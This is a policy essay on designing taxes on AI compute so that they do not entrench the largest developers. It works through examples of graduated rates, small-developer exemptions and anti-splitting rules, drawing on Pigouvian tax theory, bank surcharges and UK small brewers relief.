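# Limiting incumbent advantage from taxes on AI risk: graduated rates, small-developer exemptions and revenue recycling

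## How a tax on AI risk can protect the largest developers

An AI risk tax is a charge on developing or running AI systems, set to match the harm those systems may do to people who neither build nor buy them. The idea comes from environmental economics, where taxes on carbon and other pollutants serve the same purpose. No government appears to levy such a tax on AI, though legislators, economists and the heads of AI companies have proposed other kinds of AI tax.

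A tax on AI risk might weaken competition. A few companies lead the field (the incumbents), and a bill that one of them could pay from a few weeks' sales might bankrupt a company trying to catch up (an entrant). The tax would then give the incumbents a lasting advantage (entrenchment), whatever its effect on safety. Governments could reduce this effect by setting rates that rise with a developer's size, exempting small developers, returning the revenue, or spending it on computing power for developers who can't afford their own. All of these measures help entrants, some of which may be less careful than the incumbents.

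### A price on harm, and what to measure

Arthur Pigou, a British economist, argued in 1920 that market prices can leave out part of what an activity costs. A factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the harm the factory's smoke does to the town. Economists call this unpaid cost an externality, and a tax that corrects for it a Pigouvian tax. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the options from Carnegie Mellon University, Faivre and Cen (2026) put the right rate close to the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. At that rate, the owner expands only while one more unit is worth more than its ordinary cost plus its harm, so nobody has to order a cut in production. The tax works however the government uses the revenue, because the owner responds to the price of the next unit.

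Catastrophic risk from AI fits this pattern in one respect. The developer of a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, keeps the profits, while the small chance of an enormous loss falls on everyone, including people not yet born. But a tax inspector can't measure that risk directly, and Faivre and Cen concede that the probability and size of the loss are speculative. A government would have to tax something that it can count and that rises roughly with the danger.

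The usual candidate for what to tax is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Officials can measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or hours of chip use. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI output instead, notes that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order both used training compute as a proxy for capability and risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists a tax on each company's computing operations among the possible Pigouvian taxes on AI.

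Compute is still a crude proxy for risk. Outsiders can detect and measure computing power fairly well but have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since both run on the same chips (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A flat charge makes both more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled identical developers who split their compute between performance and safety. In their model, more expensive compute made a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α/β, where α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with the compute spent on each, and θ measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If both improve with the square root of compute, α/β is 1, so a 1% gain in performance has to reduce safety by more than 1% for the tax to help. That may well be true of frontier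 systems, but there is little evidence on how safety scales.

The relationship between compute and risk also changes as methods improve, because developers need fewer operations for the same result. *Position* raises this objection to compute as a measure of the economic value AI displaces, and it also applies to a risk tax. If next year's training methods reach today's capability with half the compute, a developer will owe half the tax on an equally capable model until someone resets the rate.

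The American bills and proposals of 2026 would tax equity, tokens (the chunks of text that models process), electricity or revenue, and none is a pure risk tax. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take a one-time tax in stock from large AI companies to start a public fund. Virginia's legislature approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use, which Faivre and Cen believe is the first of its kind in the country. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalogue from Vanderbilt University, includes taxes on AI revenue and on tokens. The aims of these measures are mostly fiscal or related to jobs and the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours. Opponents also focus on jobs and public finances. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes that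 AI will cause mass unemployment or shrink the tax base. Its concern for small firms is about those that would use AI rather than those that would build it.

### Three developers, one rate

Suppose a government charges $10m for each unit of compute, where a unit is some large fixed amount of chip time. Each unit also causes exactly $10m of expected harm to others, so the rate is right by assumption. Three developers, L, M and S (large, medium and small), have the following results for the year.

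| Developer | Compute used | Revenue | Tax owed | Tax as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 100 units | $20bn | $1,000m | 5% |
| M | 20 units | $600m | $200m | 33% |
| S | 10 units | $200m | $100m | 50% |

The government collects $1.3bn, more than three-quarters of it from L. The schedule treats all three companies the same, because the marginal rate (the tax on one more unit) and the average rate (the total tax divided by all units) are both $10m for each of them. L pays ten times as much as S because it uses ten times the compute. But L earns $200m from each unit and S earns $20m, so S has about 1% of the group's sales and nearly 8% of its tax bill.

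S's bill is a larger share of its revenue because a developer has to train a model before it can sell one. S is paying for compute now to serve customers it hopes to have later. If its sales reached $2bn on the same ten units, its bill would be 5% of revenue, just like L's. Until then, its investors have to put up most of the $100m tax, on top of the cost of the chips. Even established labs spend well ahead of their sales. By Gan's reading of one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on compute went on things other than serving paying customers. A company like L can cover such spending from the models it already sells, but S has little to sell.

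An ordinary tax on profits would spare S at this stage, because a company without profits owes nothing. Ramzanali observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax for this reason. A compute tax, however, is due whether or not the company makes a profit. Faivre and Cen argue that small firms already know how to file taxes, so they wouldn't need to build a new compliance team, as they might under AI-specific regulation. That's a fair point about paperwork, but S's main difficulty is paying the $100m.

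Passing the tax on to customers doesn't remove L's advantage either. A corrective tax works partly by raising prices, which cuts demand for the harmful activity. But L could recover its whole tax bill with a 5% price rise if it lost no sales, while S would have to raise its prices by 50% and then compete with L.

Tax as a share of revenue is only a rough measure of hardship, though. A start-up whose investors are willing to wait for a return might pay 50% of its revenue in tax for years, while a 5% tax would cause L to lose money if its profit margin were 4%. Still, a company that pays half its revenue in tax before paying for chips, staff or power depends on its investors to keep operating.

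### How much to do, and whether to start

A tax like this affects an existing developer's decision to expand differently from a new developer's decision to enter. L, the existing developer, decides whether to use a 101st unit by comparing the revenue from that unit with its cost plus $10m in tax. The $1 billion it owes on the first 100 units doesn't affect that decision. A company deciding whether to enter has to consider its total costs, including the tax on every unit. Suppose S expects $200m in revenue and has $130m in other costs. It would make $70m and enter if there were no tax, but the tax would turn that profit into a $30m loss and keep it out. This can happen even when each unit brings in more than it costs with the tax included, provided enough of the $130m is fixed spending on things like staff and data.

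Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, showed that a single tax rate can't in general get both decisions right. They took a competitive industry of identical firms, with new ones entering until profits vanish. Let each firm produce q at a cost of C(q), sell at a price P and pay a tax t per unit. Two conditions then hold in the long run:

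- P = C′(q) + t, so each firm expands until its last unit just pays for itself
- qP = C(q) + tq, so revenue just covers cost and tax

The tax adds the same amount, t, to average cost at every level of output, so it doesn't change the output at which a firm's average cost is lowest. A higher rate reduces the number of firms without changing the size of those that remain.

A per-unit tax can charge firms the wrong total when harm depends on the size of each firm as well as on the industry's total output. Suppose a firm's harm rises with the square of its output. Its last unit does twice the average harm, so a firm that pays the marginal rate on every unit pays twice the value of the harm it causes. Carlton and Loury's remedy is to add a fixed charge for each firm, equal to the harm an additional firm does minus the per-unit tax it pays. In the squared case this charge is negative, so the firm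 receives a subsidy worth half its tax. The government can deliver that subsidy by exempting half the firm's output.

Where harm depends only on the industry's total output, the fixed sum is zero and the plain tax gets everything right. The example of L, M and S is of this kind, since a unit of compute does $10m of harm whoever uses it. S pays $100m and does $100m of harm. If the market is competitive and S can't cover its costs with that sum included, then its product is worth less than the resources it uses up plus the damage it does, and its failure is no loss. (The match with AI is loose in any case. The economist Robert Kohn pointed out that the tax in this analysis falls on output and not on emissions, and a compute tax falls on an input.)

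This result makes relief for S harder to justify. A high tax bill relative to revenue isn't enough of a reason, so the case has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as investors who won't fund a sound company through its early years, or benefits of competition that the competing companies can't charge for.

### When the seller has market power

Frontier AI is far from a competitive industry of identical firms. Faivre and Cen note that training takes compute, energy, data and talent on a scale smaller rivals can't readily match. Rising training costs, fixed compliance costs and the ownership of cloud computing all favour large developers, with or without a tax.

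The rule that the tax rate should equal the harm does not hold for a firm with market power, as James Buchanan argued in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). A monopolist charges more than its last unit costs to make, so it sells less than would be best for society even before any tax. A tax equal to the full harm reduces its sales further. If the lost sales were worth more than the harm avoided, the tax is too high.

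How far should the government hold back? Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, derived a formula, which Simpson (1995), in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, restates in a form equivalent to this:

t = h − (p − c) × dQ/dE

Here h is the harm from one more unit of the thing taxed, p is the price, c is the marginal cost including the tax, and dQ/dE is how much output falls when the taxed quantity falls by one unit. Raising the tax t slightly means society loses p − c on each sale that no longer happens and gains h − t on each taxed unit avoided. The best rate is where the total loss equals the total gain.

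With the example's $10m of harm and a margin for L of $4m on each unit of service it sells, the best tax is $6m if using one unit less compute means selling one unit less service. If L can make most of the compute saving through better software, and gives up only a quarter of a unit of service, the best tax is $9m. If the margin is above $10m and L has no scope for saving compute, the formula gives a negative tax, which is a subsidy for a dangerous activity. This is a reason to be wary of applying the formula mechanically to a company that takes in $200m per unit.

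The formula gives the discount to L because L has market power, while S, which has no power over prices, would pay the full $10m. Buchanan's argument is a reason to worry about a high tax on a monopolist, but it doesn't give a government grounds to charge entrants less.

Later work qualified the result. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, found that a corrective tax can still be useful under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small. Simpson found that when two competing firms have different costs, the best tax can exceed the harm, because it may shift production from the less efficient firm to the more efficient one. A competition authority might well see that shift as entrenching the more efficient firm.

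Simpson's model can also be used to check whether a large developer might welcome the tax. At most one of the two firms can gain from a higher rate, and only if the tax raises its rival's costs by more than its own. With a straight-line demand curve, the rival's cost per unit of output has to rise more than twice as much. L uses one unit of compute for every $200m of sales and S uses one for every $20m, so the tax adds ten times as much to S's cost per dollar sold, and on these figures L would gain. The comparison is rough because much of S's compute goes on training, which it pays for up front rather than with each sale. It also leaves out L's largest potential gain, which would come from S leaving the market, because neither firm in the model can leave.

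A big developer that lobbies for a compute tax may be sincere about the risk and still stand to profit. Its opinion on the rate is especially suspect, because Simpson found that raising the tax above the level the winning firm likes best would normally lower the combined surplus of buyers and sellers. Faivre and Cen fear that lobbying will produce a weakened AI tax that protects incumbents and shifts the cost to smaller firms and users.

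Simpson concluded that Pigou's rule of setting the tax equal to the harm may be the best one in practice. Theorists can put the best tax above or below the harm by changing their assumptions about the market, and regulators can hardly ever tell which assumptions hold in a given industry. The conclusion seems right for AI too, where the harm itself is a guess. But if governments follow the rule and the number of developers matters, they need a tool other than the tax rate to influence that number.

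### Whether fewer developers would be a bad thing

If the tax does drive out M and S, compute use falls by at most 30 units, and probably by less, since L may pick up their customers and buy more chips to serve them. Some people would still count this as a success, because companies in a race may cut corners on safety. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab races harder when there are more labs.

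Others would focus on L's power. L would be alone at the frontier, free to set its prices and in sole control of a technology that could matter a great deal for politics and war. Ramzanali notes that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power. A tax that drove out L's competitors would instead concentrate that power in L.

The $10m rate doesn't account for racing or the concentration of power. It covers the harm from a unit of compute, regardless of who uses it or how many rivals they have. Racing and concentration depend on the number of developers, so they belong in the fixed sum per developer that Carlton and Loury proposed. The government should charge an additional developer an entry fee if it mainly speeds up the race, but should be willing to pay part of its bill if it mainly keeps power from collecting in one place.

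## Rates that rise with size

A government can lower a new developer's bill with a graduated AI risk tax, which charges less for the first units of compute that each developer uses. Income taxes in most countries work this way. The rate rises in steps, and each higher rate applies only to income above a threshold.

A tax rate may rise with size because large-scale development does more harm per unit, so the higher rate reflects the harm done. Or it may rise to favour small developers, who then pay for less than the harm they cause. The same rate schedule can serve either purpose, but a government needs to know which it intends before it decides how low the bottom rate should be.

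### Building the schedule

The government has to decide how to measure size. Faivre and Cen list model size, the amount of training data, compute and revenue as candidates, and they expect firms to adjust to stay under a threshold based on any of them. Revenue is a decent measure of what a company can pay, but it is a poor guide to risk because a start-up with $5bn from investors and no product would count as small while it trained a frontier model. Compute is more closely tied to the harm, and since the tax already falls on compute, officials would need only one set of records.

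A graduated rate would have to apply either to a developer's total compute for the year or to the compute behind each model. Under an annual total, a company that trains one enormous model would pay the same rate as a company that uses the same compute to answer customers' questions with small models. Measuring compute per model would distinguish the two, but it would require a rule for where one model ends and the next begins. The example below uses the annual total because it is simpler.

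Suppose the government charges $2m for each of the first 10 units a developer uses in a year and $10m for every unit after that. S uses 10 units, so it owes $20m instead of $100m. M owes $120m instead of $200m, and L owes $920m instead of $1bn. Each saves $80m, which is 40% of S's revenue, 13% of M's and 0.4% of L's. The saving brings S into the market by turning its $30m loss under the flat tax into a $50m profit.

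L and M still pay $10m for their next unit, so the low band gives neither of them a reason to use more compute. Only their average rates have changed, to $9.2m for L and $6m for M. S, however, pays only $2m for each unit it uses, although the example assumes that each unit does $10m of harm.

The government also has to decide who gets the low band. If everyone does, two-thirds of the $240m in relief goes to M and L, which a finance ministry may find hard to defend. The government could restrict the band to developers that use no more than 10 units, or give it to everyone and then recover the relief from larger developers, for example by adding $1m to the tax on each unit from the 21st to the 100th.

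| Schedule | S owes | M owes | L owes | Extra tax if S uses an 11th unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate of $10m | $100m | $200m | $1,000m | $10m |
| Low band for everyone | $20m | $120m | $920m | $10m |
| Low band only for developers with 10 units or fewer | $20m | $200m | $1,000m | $90m |
| Low band for everyone, taken back between 20 and 100 units | $20m | $120m | $1,000m | $10m |

Restricting the band creates a notch, a point where the total bill jumps. S would pay $10m for its 11th unit and also lose its $80m of relief. Taking the relief back gradually avoids the jump, but M, the developer with the best chance of catching L, would then pay $11m for each unit it added. That is more than the harm and would be the highest marginal rate in the industry. This seems a bad trade for $80m, which is a small sum to L and doesn't affect how much compute it uses.

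### If harm rises with scale

So far every unit has done the same harm. Now suppose a developer using x units does H(x) of harm in total, and H curves upwards, so each unit does more harm than the one before. The right tax on the next unit is H′(x), the slope of the curve, which rises with x. A schedule that taxes each unit at its own rate collects exactly H(x) in total, so it avoids the overcharge that Carlton and Loury found when a firm pays the last unit's rate on every unit.

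If H(x) = 0.1x², in millions of dollars, S does $10m of harm, M does $40m and L does $1bn. The right price for the next unit is $2m for S, $4m for M and $20m for L. A flat rate of $10m per unit would charge S ten times the harm it does. It would happen to charge L the right total, but only half the right price for its next unit. Under this harm function, a low rate for S reflects the harm it does rather than giving it a concession.

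Whether AI works like this is an open question. Some dangers seem to need a large model. For example, if one small model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a hundred of them can't either. But each doubling of training compute tends to improve a model's predictions by less than the one before, and nobody has measured how danger grows with compute or with better predictions. It is also much easier to believe that harm grows faster than compute for a single model than for a company, since L's 100 units might go into one giant training run or into running dozens of modest products. If rising harm is the reason for a graduated rate, the schedule should probably count each model's compute separately.

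Bank regulators already use a rising scale for this reason. They assume that the collapse of one huge bank does more damage than the collapse of several smaller ones with the same total assets. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, scores large banks on their systemic importance and sorts them into buckets. A bank in a higher bucket has to fund itself with more of its shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. This surcharge makes it more expensive to be large, though it isn't a tax.

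The banks responded partly by making themselves look smaller at the end of the financial year, when the data for their scores are taken. The committee found that they were making sizeable adjustments around that date, especially to their derivatives. Its researchers attributed about half of the year-end shrinkage in the largest banks' positions to this "window dressing", according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reported that the committee consulted on using averages instead of a single date and preferred daily averages.

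An annual compute total would be harder to manipulate, since it covers every day of the year. But developers could still reduce their tax by splitting a training run across two years. A company that does a 20-unit run within one year owes $120m. If it does half the run before New Year and half after, and uses no other compute, it owes $20m in each year, or $40m in total. Counting compute by model would prevent this.

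Fixed bands also go out of date. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting its surcharge formula every year for economic growth and inflation. Campbell, Flowers and colleagues write in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note from a body representing the largest American banks, that surcharges had risen under the old formula because the economy grew, not because the banks had become more important to it. The Federal Reserve's proposal would also cut the steps between surcharges to a tenth of a percentage point. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) reported that the average surcharge would fall from 2.7% to 2.3%. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied that the requirements should go up.

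With AI, the bands would go out of date faster. One reason to raise a 10-unit band is that developers use more compute every year, so it stops covering any serious entrant. But training methods also improve, and lowering the band may be justified once 10 units are enough to train a more dangerous model. Indexing the band to economic growth would solve neither problem, so officials would have to reset it by judgement, with L and S both lobbying them.

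A tax on a proxy for risk can also shift the risk elsewhere. After the 2008 financial crisis, several European governments taxed banks' borrowing, and some of these taxes favoured small banks: Germany's rates rose with a bank's liabilities, and Britain left the first £20bn untaxed. Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, in *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?* (2019), found that banks borrowed less, which made them safer, but also bought riskier assets. Banks with plenty of capital ended up safer overall. At banks with little capital, which were the most likely to fail, the two effects cancelled out.

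An AI developer could similarly save compute by running fewer safety tests. Under the graduated schedule, L would save $10m for each unit of testing it dropped, and S would save $2m. The low band therefore has one small safety advantage, but only because it gives S less reason to save compute of any kind, including on tests.

### Risk follows capability

A graduated rate on compute works only if large developers are the ones with the dangerous models. If S were a small laboratory whose method got as much out of 10 units of compute as L gets out of 40, it would pay the lowest rate in the industry on a model as dangerous as L's.

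Sammet and Wale faced this problem when they designed a tax on training AI models for a hackathon on AI governance. Their tax rises with the amount of training data and the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts as it learns. They considered a fee that rises steeply with model size, which would be almost nothing for small models and prohibitive for dangerous ones. They chose a linear fee instead, partly because a steep one works only if the government knows which size is dangerous.

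In one illustration, a government sets the fee for a dangerous model at $1 trillion, and somebody then finds a way to build an equally capable model with half the parameters. A fee proportional to the parameter count would fall to $500bn, which is still impossible to pay, but one that rises steeply with the count might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million.

The two-band schedule has a milder form of the same weakness. A developer that uses 40 units on a model owes $400m under the flat rate and $320m under the graduated one. If better methods cut the requirement to 10 units, the flat bill falls by 75% to $100m, while the graduated bill falls by 94% to $20m. Any tax on compute undercharges efficient developers, so the flat rate isn't a good measure of risk either. But a low first band makes the undercharging worse, and the problem grows as methods improve.

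A reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, suggested a different reason for charging some developers more. The reader argued that a fixed price makes sense for carbon because a thousand drivers do about a thousand times the harm of one. In AI, the first company to train a new generation of model advances the frontier, and companies that follow with similar or weaker models add less risk. The reader therefore proposed tying the tax to the state of the art. For example, a levy could apply to any model with at least 30% as many parameters as the current leader, and rise the further the model was above that threshold.

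Applied to compute, the rule would set the threshold at 18 units if the largest model so far took 60 units to train. Another 60-unit model would be taxed on 42 units, M's 20-unit model on two and S's 10-unit model on none. Once someone trained a 200-unit model, the threshold would move up to 60, and the next 60-unit model would owe no tax. The threshold would rise as the largest models grow, without an annual argument about where to set it.

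The argument is only partly convincing. A second model with the same dangerous abilities gives thieves another target, and its safeguards might also fail. A follower that publishes its model for anyone to download can undo the leader's restrictions. A close follower may also push the leader to hurry. The reader admitted that the argument rested on an intuition about where the risk comes from. The reader also thought that an international permit system would work better than a tax because so few companies are near the frontier.

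Even if followers do add less risk, the discount should go to developers that are behind, whatever their size. L should get it on its older and weaker models. S should get it while it trails L and lose it when it overtakes L. A schedule based on each company's annual compute would not set rates this way.

### If the low rate is a favour

Suppose harm doesn't rise with scale and followers are as dangerous as leaders. S's low rate then subsidizes a harmful activity. S will use any unit that is worth more to it than the ordinary cost plus the $2m tax. Say S would use six units if it paid the full $10m on each, but uses 10 at the low rate. If the value of the four extra units, after ordinary costs, falls evenly from $10m to $2m, they are worth $24m to S and do $40m of harm to everyone else.

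A government might accept that $16m loss to keep a competitor in business. But a flat $10m rate with an $80m credit for each developer would give S, M and L the same bills as the graduated rate at the same compute use, while keeping the price of every unit at $10m. The graduated rate is therefore hard to recommend if its only purpose is to help smaller developers.

Britain has taxed small brewers at lower rates since 2002, when the government halved the tax on beer for the smallest breweries. HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief* (2021) describes how the scheme worked and what went wrong with it. The relief was meant to offset small brewers' higher production costs, and did not rest on any belief that their beer was less harmful.

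A brewery that made up to 5,000 hectolitres a year (about 880,000 pints) paid half the normal duty on all of it. Above that size it paid this share of the normal rate, where P was its output in the previous year:

(P − 2,500) / P

Once a brewery produced more than 5,000 hectolitres, it paid full duty on all but 2,500 of them, so the value of the relief stopped growing and the brewery paid full duty on each additional hectolitre. At first the relief ended abruptly at 30,000 hectolitres, where one more hectolitre cost a brewer about £128,000. In 2004 the government replaced that cutoff with a gradual withdrawal between 30,000 and 60,000 hectolitres. Breweries in that range paid 108.33% of the normal duty on each hectolitre they added.

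Brewers complained for years that the scheme penalised growth. The duty doubled on the next hectolitre after 5,000, which raised the total cost of producing it by 30% for beer of ordinary strength. The Treasury estimated that a brewer of 4% beer would have to grow from 5,000 to 113,000 hectolitres before its savings from scale made up for the lost relief, though it warned that the figure was illustrative. One brewer that had grown past the threshold called the effect "truly brutal". Another told officials that it kept output just under 5,000 hectolitres when it could have made 6,000.

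The tax records don't show many brewers doing the same. If the threshold held back many brewers, they should cluster just below it. In 2019 about 35 breweries made between 4,001 and 5,000 hectolitres, the same 2% of the industry as in 2002, and about 85 were in the next group up. The Treasury still concluded that the scheme made brewers less willing to expand. Its cost estimates support that view, but the scheme may have affected the actual output of only a few firms.

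The same complaint would carry less weight against an AI risk tax. S's 11th unit does $10m of harm, so S should pay $10m for it, as L does. That price looks like a penalty on growth only because the first 10 units were taxed too little. But a marginal rate above the harm, like the brewers' 108.33%, does penalise growth.

The government decided to smooth the steps in duty rates, and HM Treasury's *Small Brewers Relief Technical consultation response* (2021) set out a new model with marginal rates of 50%, 55%, 75%, 85% and 100% of the normal duty. Above 30,000 hectolitres, the marginal rate would be about 107% until the relief ran out at 100,000 hectolitres.

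| Output in hectolitres | Old average rate | New average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 63.8% |
| 20,000 | 87.5% | 74.4% |
| 30,000 | 91.7% | 82.9% |
| 60,000 | 100% | 95.1% |

Medium-sized brewers gained most, and some small ones lost. The small brewers' trade association regretted that some members making between 2,500 and 5,000 hectolitres would pay more, but it welcomed the end of the "cliff edges", according to the Morning Advertiser's *Brewers welcome Small Brewer Relief changes* (2021).

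A similar scale took effect in August 2023 as Small Producer Relief, which also covers cider, wine and spirits below 8.5% alcohol. It measures a producer's size by the pure alcohol it makes rather than the volume of drink. The old rules gave more relief for stronger beer. A brewery making 10,000 hectolitres got £190,800 if its beer was 4% alcohol and £238,500 if it was 5%. Relief on packaged beer of ordinary strength now peaks at about £515,000 a year, based on the discount tables in the UK government's *How to work out your Alcohol Duty rates*.

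Smoothing the steps of a risk tax would spread the discount to more units. Suppose the government charges $2m for each of the first 10 units, $5m for each of the next 10, $8m for each of the 10 after that and $10m for each further unit. S still owes $20m and can grow without a sudden jump in price. But M now owes $70m and pays $5m for its last unit, which does $10m of harm. This undercharging is a smaller problem for a beer duty than for a tax on catastrophic risk.

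There is little sign that the relief produced competitors for the big brewers, which is the outcome that matters most for AI. The number of breweries rose from about 450 in 2002 to about 2,000 in 2019, and the Treasury thought the relief had probably helped. But the growth had begun more than a decade earlier, and the number of spirits producers in England rose from 23 to 228 in nine years without any relief. The economists Geoff Pugh, John Wyld and David Tyrrall found that small breweries started up faster after 2002 but survived no better. The Treasury suspected that pub companies and wholesalers had taken the benefit by bargaining prices down. The share of breweries making more than 20,000 hectolitres fell from 12% to about 4%, mostly because so many tiny ones had opened.

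A low band for compute could end the same way, with plenty of developers the size of S and none that threatens L's position. Cloud companies that rent chips to start-ups might capture part of the relief by raising their prices, as the pub companies seem to have done. M is more likely to challenge L, but its $80m is only 13% of its revenue. To stop L from dominating the frontier, the relief has to reach developers well above the smallest size, whose models are more likely to be dangerous.

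### Splitting up to pay less

A large company can reduce its tax under a rising rate by splitting up. If L splits into 10 affiliates with 10 units each, every affiliate stays in the low band and the group owes $200m instead of $920m. Under the flat rate, L would owe $1bn either way. Any tax whose rate rises with firm size has this problem. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates on the profits of the largest companies, mainly to protect government revenue, and concedes that companies would have a strong incentive to split into smaller legal entities.

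Developers could also split up the training instead of the company. If the fee climbs steeply with the amount of data, a developer can train on one small batch at a time and pay the low rate on each. This is another reason Sammet and Wale preferred a fee that rises in proportion to the data, so that the fees for the batches add up to the fee for the whole. They would also make developers record how much data went into a model, so that anyone who trained it further would start from that figure rather than zero. A commenter suggested that a developer might train parts of a model separately and join them afterwards. Someone who replied doubted that this would work for the most capable systems, which may have to be large during training to learn complicated things.

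British alcohol duty deals with split companies by requiring connected producers to combine their output before they work out their discount. The UK government's *How your business set up can affect your eligibility* gives family relationships, business partnerships and common control as examples of a connection. The government's *Alcohol Duty Review Consultation response* (2022) defended the rule by arguing that connected breweries share overheads and that a brewery could otherwise split itself artificially. Tax officials can waive the rule where it would be unfair.

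Some of the other British rules would also work well for AI. Strong drinks don't qualify for the relief, but they still count towards a producer's size, so a big distiller can't claim the relief by opening a small brewery. A compute tax would need the same rule for a technology giant with a new AI laboratory. The government also considered excluding small firms that buy spirit from a large distillery and add flavouring, because they benefit from the large distillery's scale. The nearest equivalent in AI is a small developer that takes a large company's model and trains it a little further. The developer may use very little compute itself, but the model's abilities come mostly from the large company's compute.

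Taxing merged firms as one can make mergers expensive. Two developers the size of S owe $20m each, but if they merge they owe $120m, which is $80m more for the same compute. British brewers had the same problem. If two breweries making 5,000 hectolitres each merged, their tax discount immediately fell from 50% to 25%. The government now phases in the higher rate over three years if both firms qualified for relief before the merger. Firms that separate and then merge again within seven years don't get the phase-in. A similar phase-in would make sense for an AI tax, because merging is one of the quicker ways for small developers to reach the scale of a large one.

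The British tests may be too narrow for AI companies, which can depend on each other without common control. A cloud company might own a third of a start-up, supply all its chips and sell its models. If the tax authority treats them as one firm, the start-up loses its low band. If it treats them as two, the cloud company could place part of its training with several such partners and pay $2m a unit for it. Adding up all the compute behind each model, whoever supplied it, would prevent most of this avoidance. A group could still spread many small models across separate companies, but that matters less if the danger comes mainly from large ones.

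## Exempting small developers

A government can also exempt small developers entirely. The sponsors of the American tax bills of 2026 mostly say they want to tax large companies, and some of the bills set a size below which nobody pays.

Suppose the government exempts developers that use 15 or fewer units of compute a year. A developer above that threshold owes $10m for every unit, including the first 15. S saves its whole $100m bill, while M still owes $200m and L still owes $1bn.

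### Why let anyone off

Collecting a tax costs money, and much of that cost is the same for a small taxpayer as for a big one. An inspector has to learn how a developer keeps its compute records whether it runs 50 chips or 50,000. Dharmapala, Slemrod and Wilson modelled this fixed cost per firm in *Tax policy and the missing middle* (2011). They found that a government that taxes every firm in an industry should add a flat fee equal to the cost of collection, so that firms take that cost into account. They also found that if the government can set a cutoff instead, it may do better to exempt a sizeable number of firms. Many tax offices already depend on a few big payers. In a typical African or Middle Eastern country, fewer than 1% of taxpayers provide more than 70% of the revenue.

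This argument supports only a low threshold. A corrective tax benefits society by reducing harmful compute, since the payment itself only transfers money. In the earlier example, S used six units at the full $10m rate, and each further unit was worth less to it than the one before. If that value keeps falling at the same rate, S would use 11 units without the tax. The five extra units would be worth $25m to S but do $50m of harm, so taxing S gains society $25m a year, far more than an audit should cost. For a developer a hundredth of S's size with the same pattern of values, the gain would be $250,000. If an audit costs about that much, the threshold should be near a tenth of a unit. That would exempt university groups and start-ups that lightly adapt other people's models, but not S.

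Supporters of exemptions also point out that one small developer does little harm. But if every unit does the same harm, a hundred developers using one unit each do as much harm as L. The argument is stronger if small models can't do anything dangerous, because the right tax on them is then zero.

An exemption can also affect whether small developers enter the market. It turns S's $30m loss under the flat tax into a $70m profit, but the low band of $2m a unit already gives S a $50m profit. The extra $20m of relief therefore affects entry only for developers with weaker prospects than S.

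Economists have generally supported lighter rules for small firms, which they call tiering. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modelled a regulator that taxes harm, where collecting the tax costs both the regulator and the firm money. In their model, when compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, tiering can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. In *Regulation and small business*, a survey for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska found that uniform requirements burden small businesses more relative to their size. They concluded that tiering can raise the net benefit of a rule but also gives small firms a reason not to grow.

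### The harm that exempt firms do

The Harvard economist Louis Kaplow makes the most thorough case against generous exemptions. He points out that Brock and Evans assume the government can observe each firm's productivity. A real government sees only a firm's size, which the firm can change. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), he asks where to set the threshold in that case.

In his model, firms differ in their production costs. Each unit of output causes harm h_N if the firm is exempt and a smaller harm, h_R, if it follows the regulation. Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit. Firms that produce no more than q_E are exempt. The most efficient firms exceed this threshold and comply, firms of middling efficiency limit their output to exactly q_E, and the least efficient would produce less than that anyway.

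Now raise the threshold slightly. A few complying firms cut their output from q_R to q_E to escape the rule, and the firms already at the threshold each produce a little more. The change in welfare is

(h_R × q_R − h_N × q_E) × (number of firms that drop down) + the sum, over firms at the threshold, of (price − marginal cost − h_N)

When a firm shrinks to qualify for the exemption, the total harm it does can either increase or decrease. For example, a complying firm that makes 20 units and does $6m of harm with each does $120m in all. If it shrinks to 15 exempt units at $10m each, its total harm rises to $150m. But if the regulation were weaker and cut the harm only to $8m a unit, the firm's total would fall from $160m to $150m, and society would be better off.

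Compliance costs don't appear in the formula. A firm on the verge of shrinking to qualify for the exemption is indifferent between the two sizes, so its savings on compliance would exactly equal its lost profit, leaving only the harm to count. Compliance costs still affect which firms are on the margin, but the effect can go either way. High compliance costs are therefore a weaker argument for exempting small firms than they seem. If exempt output is harmful enough, the best threshold is zero however high compliance costs are, because an exemption also brings in firms so inefficient that their output is worth barely more than it costs to make, even before counting the harm.

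An exemption can also move production towards the firms that are least careful about the harm. Kaplow cites evidence from the United States that production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this increased air pollution. Under an AI risk tax, some of L's customers would move to S because S would have no tax to pass on. Each unit they bought would cause the same harm as before, but no one would pay tax on it.

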